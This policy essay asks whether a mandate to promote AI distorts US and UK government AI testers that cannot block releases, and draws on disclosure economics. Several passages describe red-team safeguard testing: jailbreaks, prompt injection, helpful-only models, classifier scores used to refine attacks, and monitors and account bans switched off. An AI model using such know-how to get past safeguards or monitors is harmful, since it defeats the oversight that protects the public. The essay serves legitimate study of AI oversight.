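# Does a mandate to promote AI matter when a government AI tester cannot block releases?

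## AI testing bodies that can test a model but not stop its release

Several governments run technical bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before public release. The US has a small center inside its Commerce Department, which has been renamed twice, and the UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both depend on voluntary access, which a company grants by agreement and may withdraw. Neither has enforcement power, the legal authority to compel access, impose changes, fine a company or stop a release. If the testers find that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, the company that built it still decides whether and when to release it.

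The US center also has a written promotion mandate, which is an official task of advancing an industry's growth, adoption or competitive position. UK AISI has a softer version, and for most of its existence it was part of a ministry whose stated purpose was economic growth. Observers disagree about how much that matters. A tester that cannot block releases has an effect only through what it publishes, how it words its findings, and what it tells companies and officials in private.

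### What a pre-deployment evaluation is

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its public release. When the British government founded the UK body, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out what these tests cover in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Some measure how well a model could help an attacker, for example with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons. Others test the safeguards meant to prevent this. The department also wanted tests for harm to society (manipulation, bias, effects on democracy) and for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

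The American list is narrower and more concrete. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST's December 2025 recruitment notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, gives a fair picture of the center's daily work. In cybersecurity, the staff measure how well a model finds software flaws, writes code to exploit them, and automates the routine steps around both. In biology, they look at molecular prediction and design. To test safeguards, they try jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). They also study whether anyone can detect backdoors (hidden behaviors activated by a trigger).

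Readers need separate findings on what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Two models might both be able to help design a toxin, but one refuses under every attack the testers try, while the other complies after an hour of attacks.

These tests don't produce a pass or a fail. The British department warned at the outset that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do, and it ruled out labeling any system "safe". It hoped instead that they would give an early warning. The findings therefore depend heavily on the testers' judgment about which tests to run, which other models to compare, what to put in the headline, and how strongly to word it. Together, these choices make up the framing of a finding. One of them is whether to use a held-out benchmark, a test whose questions stay private so that no model can have trained on them. Public test questions tend to end up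 in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will appear more capable than it is.

The British founding paper said the institute would share results "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. In practice, according to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute would publish selected portions of its results, withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security material, and keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. The US center works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

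Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But secrecy also makes it hard to detect selective publication, which means releasing some findings and withholding others based on their content. Outsiders can't tell whether a report was withheld because it is hazardous or because it is embarrassing.

### The US center's tasks and powers

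The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the end of September 2026 President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The center was renamed as a result, and by 12 October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

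The June 2025 change is the one that matters for the mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce set out the tasks in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and they are still in force. The current list, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

| Task, June 2025 | Testing or promotion? |
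|---|---|
| Evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers | Testing |
| Look for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Testing |
| Develop evaluation methods, and run evaluations, with other federal agencies | Testing |
| Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Some of each |
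| Assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Testing, with national advantage as its subject |
| Serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research | Some of each |
| "Evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Lutnick's own words) | Promotion |
| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments | Promotion |
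| Ensure US dominance of international AI standards | Promotion |

Most of the center's listed duties are testing or other technical work. The promotional part is short but specific. The center examines American models for dangerous capabilities, and it must also argue abroad against rules that would bind the companies that make them. Being the "primary point of contact" could mean only that companies have one office to call when they want a model tested, or it could mean that the center comes to treat the companies as its clients.

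The center is to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but to search for backdoors and covert behavior only in adversaries' systems. This imbalance is limited, because the department promised in its introduction to identify vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the security work that NIST described six months later is not restricted to any country's systems.

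Even at the time, people disagreed about how much the mandate had changed beyond the rhetoric. The department advertised the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more oversight of AI, responded fairly positively. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and asked Congress to give it enough resources and authority.

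The center lacks regulatory authority. NIST is not a regulator, which partly explains its good standing with lawmakers. "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," the legal analyst Thomas Leithauser told News From The States. The center could not draw on a broader federal AI law either. Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad regulatory authority over AI when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came out, the same week as Lutnick's announcement.

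Proposals since then differ in how much power they would give the government over AI companies. MeriTalk described a bill that would write the center into statute but still have it work through voluntary standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models in September 2026. That same month, the White House asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance, and put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

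### The UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a larger budget, £66 million a year, but much the same formal position. According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It says it tests leading systems before and after release, informs British and allied officials about emerging risks, and works with companies to make their models safer. It has also run joint tests with its American counterpart.

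The British institute had a promotional role from the start, though a different one from its American counterpart. Ministers expected it to make AI safer and thereby "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain. Adoption was meant to follow from good safety work, and the institute had no separate job of lobbying for the industry. That is a milder thing to ask of a tester than winning a standards contest. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, he explained that the new name better fitted its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). The government's public announcement, which the trade body ADS Group reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established*, also said that a revitalized institute would raise public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the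 economy. That aim is not entirely harmless, because an alarming test result does the opposite, at least in the short run.

The institute was originally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The National Audit Office's summary of the department's purpose listed driving economic growth first. In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government distributed the department's functions among other ministries and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the center of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

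The move took the institute out of a growth ministry but kept it close to growth policy. The same reorganization created an AI Taskforce to lead the government's AI strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer until September, became both its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Because her taskforce role is in security, she may be as likely to bring safety concerns into growth policy as to bring growth concerns into the institute.

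The reorganization did not give the institute legal power. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions. The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), was that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that a year later the institute still relied on companies' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then included both missing powers in its list of gaps in British policy. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has one section on the lack of statutory access to models and another on the power to stop.

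Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory independent testing in December 2026, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. This argument about Britain's economic interest directly affects how much power its testers will have.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

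The classic warning against having one agency both promote and regulate a technology comes from nuclear power. In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two duties belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law splitting the commission that October, and in January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and the new Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

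The Atomic Energy Commission resembles CAISI on paper, but it could refuse to license a reactor, whereas CAISI cannot stop a model's release. The Commission also wrote the requirements that its licensees had to meet. It was trying to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry", so its decisions about how strict to be also affected how fast the industry could grow. If it favored growth, it could approve a plant it should have refused.

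The AI testers do not license models, so a company can release one without their approval. If the harm in the nuclear case came from lenient licensing, it cannot recur here in that form.

The problem could perhaps recur in another form. Safety rules are public, so the commission's critics could read its radiation standards and explain why they thought them too loose. Outsiders cannot dispute an evaluation that was never published, or notice that a private warning to a company was gentler than the data justified. Some critics of the US center already fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, according to ABC News.

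The nuclear precedent therefore does not settle whether a promotion mandate does harm when the tester can only publish findings, choose their wording and give private advice. Critics of the mandate say it does, because a wish to help the industry can distort all three and the tester has nothing else to rely on. Defenders of a close relationship with industry answer that companies open their unreleased models only to a body they see as a partner, so a tester with no interest in their success would soon have little to test. Others think the mandate is a distraction, because if no statute protects the tester and politicians can redirect it at will, it will follow the wishes of whoever holds office, whatever its official tasks are.

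## The case that a promotional mission can bend the tester's only lever

The critics' argument starts from the tester's dependence on other people. If its staff discover that a new model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network, this matters only if someone else learns of it and acts. The company might add a safeguard, for example, or a health ministry might decide not to buy the model. Anything that makes the tester's information less complete or its warnings milder therefore weakens the only effect it has.

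When a licensing agency approves a reactor or a drug, it issues a dated decision with reasons, which opponents can challenge in court. If a tester that cannot block releases never writes a report, there is no decision for anyone to appeal.

A promotional mission can slant what the tester publishes even if every sentence is accurate, because it gives the staff a reason to settle close calls the same way. Suppose a model completes 12 of 20 simulated network attacks, and the best earlier model completed 11. The staff could accurately headline the result "Little change from existing models" or "Completes most attacks". They could compare the model with a stronger foreign one or with last year's weaker one. They could publish before the release, while customers are still deciding, or two months afterward. They could also have spent the week on biology instead and had no cyberattack result to publish.

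A written promotion mandate also changes what a superior may properly ask for. Asking for an alarming paragraph to be toned down for the industry's sake is improper in a body that only tests, but if the body has an official duty to "enhance U.S. innovation", the superior can cite that duty to defend the request. This is perhaps the best reason to think that the words of the mandate matter apart from the politics of whoever is in charge.

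A promotional tester has an incentive to publish bad news about a rival country's models, because problems with a Chinese system help American companies sell theirs. If the argument is right, the tester will therefore publish bad news about rivals' models more readily than about American ones.

### Who makes the argument about AI testers

Few people have made the whole argument about AI testers, but several have made parts of it. The most direct version comes from talks within the House Science Committee in the summer of 2026, when some lawmakers considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. They worried that the Commerce Department's main mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", could conflict with the center's safety work.

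The day after Secretary Lutnick announced the new center, Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, called his language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick had promised to hold developers to national security standards and also promised that standards would not limit them.

By late 2026 the complaints were sharper. ABC News reported the fear that officials might mute the center's findings and quoted Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, who hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" could make policy. Her September memo with Nicholas Garcia, the Federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), had proposed a federal clearinghouse that would assign private auditors to AI companies so that no company could pick its own. It gave "increased partisan influence on agencies" as one reason. That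 same month, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for mandatory, independent evaluations, in a letter that ARI (2026) published.

These critics blame different things. The coalition's letter is about companies that set their own rules, and the clearinghouse memo is about partisan pressure on agencies in general. Only the lawmakers worry specifically about a growth mission. So fewer critics claim that the promotional task itself does harm than the general unease about independence would suggest.

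The AI Security Institute, the British government's tester, gives the narrow claim some support. It holds that third-party evaluations often owe their legitimacy to testers who are independent and have no competing interests, even when they decide which risks to test. If that is right, a conflict of interest does damage even where every measurement is sound. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on AI and society, interviewed dozens of people who work on AI evaluations for *Safety first?* (2024). *Safety first?* warned that people can game the results by choosing which evaluations to run. Many of the evaluators thought that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. The institute traced this mainly to commercial incentives inside the companies, but a government tester that borrows the companies' tests would have the same bias.

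### Why hiding bad results ought to fail

Economic theory gives a strong reason to think selective publication shouldn't work. In the relevant models, a sender can hide information but not falsify it, which seems a fair description of a government laboratory. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to two papers from 1981.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples. They know that the seller has counted, and they can check any label for free after the sale. If buyers assumed that an unlabeled box held 50 apples, a seller with more than 50 would earn more by labeling it. Buyers therefore conclude that unlabeled boxes hold fewer than 50, which gives a seller with 40 apples a reason to label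 too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until buyers treat an unlabeled box as empty and the seller might as well label every box.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

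The reasoning about the salesman also applies to a promotional AI tester. If everybody knew that the center had tested a model and was free to publish the result, a missing report would be as damning as a bad one. The center would then gain nothing by hiding a bad report, so a promotion mandate could not do harm through selective publication, however much the staff wanted to help.

Grossman and Milgrom both stated the strong conditions their results depend on. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying the case where it is uncertain how much data the salesman has, but did not analyze it.

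### Why it can succeed when nobody knows what was tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold information that they could release without harming the business. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information. A manager who announces no earnings forecast may be hiding a bad one or may never have made one. Investors can't assume the worst about every silent company, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers who have no news.

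A small example shows how much this protects an AI tester. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious problem. The tester examines half of the models, picked without regard to quality, and its tests are always right. It finds 10 models with a problem and 40 without, then publishes the 40 clean results and withholds the 10 bad ones.

The public now sees good reports on 40 models and no report on the other 60. The tester knows that 10 of those 60 are dangerous. It never examined the other 50, of which 10 are dangerous and 40 are sound. A model with no report therefore has a 20-in-60 chance of being dangerous, or 33%. If the public had known which 50 models the tester examined, it could have been certain that any of them without a report was dangerous.

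The reader in this example reasons correctly. She knows that the tester withholds bad results, so she raises her estimate from 20% to 33%. But for ten of those models, the tester's own figure is 100%. A hospital that relied on her estimate and refused any model with more than a 50% chance of a serious problem would accept all ten. A reader who doesn't suspect selective publication would be even less accurate about these models, because she would stay at 20%.

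The general formula is short. If a share *p* of models has a problem and the tester examines a share *t* of them, the chance that an unreported model has a problem is *p* / (1 − *t*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 20%, it gives these values:

| Share of models tested | Chance of a serious problem, given silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

A tester can stay silent about a bad result most safely when it examines few models. A center with a budget of $10 million has an honest reason not to test every model. If it tested one and disliked the result, it could say nothing, and outsiders could assume it had lacked the money to test that model.

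Outsiders' knowledge of the tester also matters. In Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors learn with some probability whether a company has received information. As that probability rises, the company becomes willing to disclose worse news.

Unraveling would still be incomplete even if outsiders knew that a test took place. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad and inconclusive ones, so buyers can no longer treat silence as proof of low quality. This fits AI evaluations well, since they are often inconclusive. Legitimate secrecy has the same effect. Suppose everybody knows that the tester examines all 100 models. It withholds the 20 bad results, along with 20 clean ones that contain sensitive detail about how the tests work.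 Only half of the 40 withheld results are bad, so the chance that silence means a bad result falls from 100% to 50%.

American practice in 2026 looked closer to Dye's model than to Grossman's. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders have trouble working out which models the government examines and what it examines them for.

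Companies' own documents fill part of the gap. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US center found. The American staff could plausibly have found nothing, found something and told only the company, or had too little time to look, and a reader can't tell which. A tester with a promotional motive would benefit from that uncertainty, whether or not the US center has.

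### How an accurate report can steer its reader

A tester can be selective in subtler ways than withholding whole reports. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium of that game, the salesman always reports the most favorable ones. An AI evaluation closely resembles this game, because it can involve dozens of tests and most readers will see only two or three numbers in a headline.

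Choosing which results to report can change a model's average score a lot. If a model's scores on different safety tests are spread evenly between 0 and 100, its true average is 50. A tester who runs five tests and reports the best three will show an average of about 67, while one who runs 20 and reports the best three will show about 90 for the same model. Readers can discount the reported average only if they know how many tests were run.

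A rule requiring the tester to publish every result would stop this, but the tester could still choose a test that suits its purpose. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) illustrates this problem with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation, but the prosecutor decides how to investigate.

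Out of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, a perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that points to all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. A judge who sees this evidence against a defendant puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50%, and convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, and half of them are wrong. Nobody has made a false statement, and the judge knows throughout that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

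An AI promoter wants the opposite verdict, and the same method works just as well for that. Suppose hospitals will adopt a model only if the chance of a serious problem is 10% or less, and 20 models in 100 have one. Without evidence, they adopt none. A thorough test clears the 80 sound models. A weaker test, with a day of attempted jailbreaks instead of a month, might clear the same 80 and miss the problem in another eight. About 9% of the 88 cleared models are then faulty, which is still within the hospitals' limit. The promoter gains eight adoptions by weakening the test, and the testers can still truthfully report that they found no serious problem in any model they cleared.

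Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that the sender gains from this sort of persuasion only if the receiver wouldn't otherwise do what the sender wants. For AI, the case where the receiver would do it anyway may be more worrying, because companies need no approval to release a model and many customers buy without waiting for one. When customers are already willing to buy, an informative test can only reduce sales, so the promoter's best choice is a test that reveals nothing, or no test.

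The model gives the sender more freedom than a real tester has. Its prosecutor can choose any investigation, while a real testing team is constrained by professional standards, a limited set of methods and colleagues who would object to an obviously weak test. Weak tests also have innocent causes, such as a short access period or an immature science. An outsider who spots one therefore learns that the report deserves less weight, but very little about anyone's motives.

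### The promoter's need for credibility

All of this assumes that the tester cannot say anything false. That assumption is reasonable for published data but less so for private advice. When an official asks the center whether a new model is worrying, the center may give a short answer by phone that nobody will check.

Economists call such communication cheap talk because the sender can send any message as easily as any other. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender who wants something slightly different from what the receiver wants, when both know it. They found that the sender reports only which broad band the truth falls in. If officials believed exact scores, the sender would shade each one a little, and officials would learn to ignore the exact figure. The sender can report a broad band honestly because claiming the next band up would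 lead officials to believe something further from the truth than even the sender wants.

Suppose that models' safety runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The official wants an accurate estimate, and the tester wants the official to think each model is five points safer than it is. The most informative reporting that can last sorts models into three bands: 0 to 13, 13 to 47, and 47 to 100. The top band, "fairly safe", covers more than half of all models. With a bias of one point, seven bands are possible, but with a bias of 25 points or more, the official learns nothing.

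This result also supplies the best argument for a promotional tester, because the promoter loses from vagueness too. Sobel and Crawford showed, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the truth, both sides prefer the most informative arrangement available. A tester known to shade its findings can't reassure a foreign bank about an American model, even an excellent one. If the center's task is to help American companies win customers, a reputation for candor is the most useful thing it can offer them, and a sensible promoter would protect it.

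Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that such an agency advances innovation and trustworthiness together. Chris Fall, then the center's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). As a director with a mandate to promote AI, he had good reason to believe what he said.

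The objection is convincing where the tester reports repeatedly and others can check its findings. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never deal again, because that gives the seller the greatest incentive to mislead. A government tester, however, expects to keep publishing. If it reports that a released model scores 60% on a public benchmark, a university laboratory can rerun the benchmark within days. If it sends a company a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, the company's engineers can try it that afternoon. An error in either case would embarrass the tester and make its next report less persuasive.

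Much of a tester's most important work is harder to check. Outsiders can't rerun a classified biology test or a held-out benchmark, and before release they don't have the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found this weakness in a neighboring part of the American system. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capability and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu warned in the memo that this arrangement, with no outside validation, "weakens the framework's credibility". Her criticism doesn't depend on a promotional motive, but concern for its reputation would restrain a tester with that motive least when outsiders can't check its judgments.

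Even if problems in cleared models eventually come to light, they may not show that a tester is lenient. Suppose that 5% of the models a careful tester clears are later found to have a serious problem, compared with 10% for a lenient tester. Over 20 cleared models, the careful tester would average one failure and the lenient tester two. But the careful tester would still have two or more failures about a quarter of the time by chance. A body that publishes a handful of reports a year could therefore be lenient for a long time before anyone could tell from its record.

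The people who decide may not wait that long either. A soft report pleases a minister this month, but the institution loses trust years later, probably under another director. Fall held the job for only a few months, and his predecessor held it for days.

The reply is weakest when a tester withholds findings. Fear for its reputation will discourage a tester from publishing something false, because somebody might refute it, but nobody can refute a finding that was never published. A promotional tester could publish only accurate reports, withhold the worst results for its own country's companies, and still earn a better reputation for reliability each year.

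## The case that partnership with industry makes testing possible

Defenders of a close relationship with industry think the hard part of testing is getting a model to examine, which the critics take for granted. Because access is voluntary, the tester sees an unreleased model only if the company expects to gain by sharing it. The company might gain expertise it can't hire, free help in finding security holes, or the goodwill of officials. A company that sees the tester as an adversary will refuse to share its model.

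When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the renamed center in June 2025, he said he wanted "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told CIO Dive that a continued emphasis on voluntary testing would promote American innovation and protect national security. Industries don't usually lobby for bigger budgets for their inspectors, but the council also asked the administration and Congress to give the center enough resources, and ABC News reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers for more money and support for it.

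The center's directors talked about partnership before and after it received a mandate to promote AI. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Elizabeth Kelly, who led the center when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation." In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Chris Fall, the director in May 2026, said collaboration with companies helped the center expand its work "in the public interest."

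Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina and a strong supporter of the industry, made this case in a letter to the White House, released in June 2026 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that NIST's experts had become "a trusted resource" for leading American developers by working with them. He had read that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings, and he wanted publication to continue as far as possible because open results help other researchers.

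A small calculation shows how much this argument could justify. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious problem. An aloof tester gets access to 10 models and publishes everything it finds. A friendly tester gets access to 50, tells the companies about problems privately, and publishes nothing bad. The aloof tester will find about two of the faulty models and the friendly one about ten. If companies fix half the problems that testers show them, the friendly tester's work leads to about five repairs and the aloof tester's to about one. Even if publicity made companies fix everything the aloof tester found, that would be only about two repairs.

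The friendly tester does better here because of two assumptions: that its private warnings are candid, and that friendliness multiplies its access by five. The record of who has had access to what gives some evidence about the second.

### What access adds to public use

Anyone can test a public chatbot by typing into it, but if it refuses to help with a dangerous pathogen, the tester may not know why. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the question. The difference matters because an attacker may get around a filter but can't extract knowledge the model lacks.

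A company can help a government tester by giving it several versions of a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed description of how this works. The company supplied models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses. It also supplied "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual tendency to refuse. These let testers measure a model's abilities directly and judge how harmful its answers were.

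Anthropic also let the testers see the scores from its classifiers, programs that read a conversation and estimate whether it is harmful. An ordinary attacker learns only that the filter blocked a message, but a tester who sees that a new wording has lowered the score from, say, 0.9 to 0.7 knows she is getting closer and can keep refining it. The company shared internal documents too, including the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and the specific requests they were supposed to block, so the testers knew where to look.

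OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes comparable help that the company gave UK AISI in testing its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that it would not keep interrupting the work, and built special configurations in response to the testers' findings. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again.

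These rounds of testing take months, so they have to begin before release for the product to benefit at launch. A tester who first sees a model on launch day can still report a weakness, but attackers can also access the model that day. Both companies said they had fixed flaws that the government testers found.

Early access can help testers find flaws even after a product is released. CAISI's staff had access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, before its release in July 2025, and used the time to learn how it was built. They then attacked the released version and found two security flaws that nobody had reported.

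The special conditions also make the results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers can't read its monitors' reasoning or turn off its account bans. By the end of the work on biological misuse, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and it set off many alarms while developing them. After such a test, an institute can truthfully announce that it broke the safeguards, but it will mislead readers unless it also explains what help it had.

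Testing a model that anyone can download does not require a partnership with its developer. The center needed no agreement with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, to evaluate its freely available models. The partnership argument therefore applies mainly to the closed models of a few American companies, and the center also has an official task of helping those companies.

### The agreements and their terms

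OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. Each company was to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

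Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed on 5 May 2026 with agreements that also cover tests before and after release. By then the center had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy program. NIST added that experts from across the government could take part, that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and that developers often supplied models with reduced or missing safeguards.

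The center reported that day that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total includes work on models already in public use, and NIST did not break it down by company or year. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many evaluations took place before deployment, or whether companies became more forthcoming after the center received its mandate to promote AI.

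The public knows much less about what the companies received in return. In 2024 NIST declined to release the texts of the agreements because of "commercial sensitivities", a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). NIST announced the 2026 agreements in a short press release, and the Commerce Department removed a web page about them the same month, according to Transformer. NIST did not disclose in either year's announcement how long before release a company must hand over a model, which findings the center must keep confidential, or whether a company may read a report before publication, ask for changes or block its publication.

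Company review of the center's reports matters most to this dispute. If companies can veto a report, they can choose which results are published, and the center's own motives matter little. If they can only correct errors and remove trade secrets, the center decides whether to publish unfavorable results, and its mandate to promote AI could affect that decision.

How the testers' findings were published in 2025 gives a hint about the arrangement, though not about its written terms. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the testing on 12 September. Almost two weeks later, the center published a brief notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which referred readers to the companies' websites for details. The British institute also referred readers there. The public therefore learned what two governments had found mainly from the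 companies whose products had the flaws. The companies described real and sometimes embarrassing weaknesses, but ones they had repaired or were already working on.

The two governments also described the purpose of the work differently. The American center wrote that the president had told it to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks", and that it had "assisted American AI developers". The UK AI Security Institute said its purpose was to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Staff from the two bodies had worked together on the same products, so their different missions evidently didn't prevent them from doing much the same tests.

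Better technology might eventually reduce the need for trust. The center has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computation between organizations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. This kind of work aims to let a tester run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing what the other wants to protect. A company with that assurance would have less reason to care whether the tester was friendly to it.

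### Access without a promotion mandate

Nine months before the center received its promotion mandate, when it still had "safety" in its name, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models. They did so, and before the end of 2024 the American and British institutes had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

This comparison is imperfect because the old institute was never purely a watchdog. It was also part of the Commerce Department, and NIST described its task as developing tests and guidelines that would "help accelerate safe AI innovation". But it had no duty to fight foreign regulation on the companies' behalf or to secure American dominance of technical standards, and two of the leading companies still signed agreements with it.

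They may have wanted official goodwill even then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement and stressed that testing should happen "at a national level", Nextgov/FCW reported. That same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed that would impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. Working with a federal tester made it easier to argue that states should not impose their own rules.

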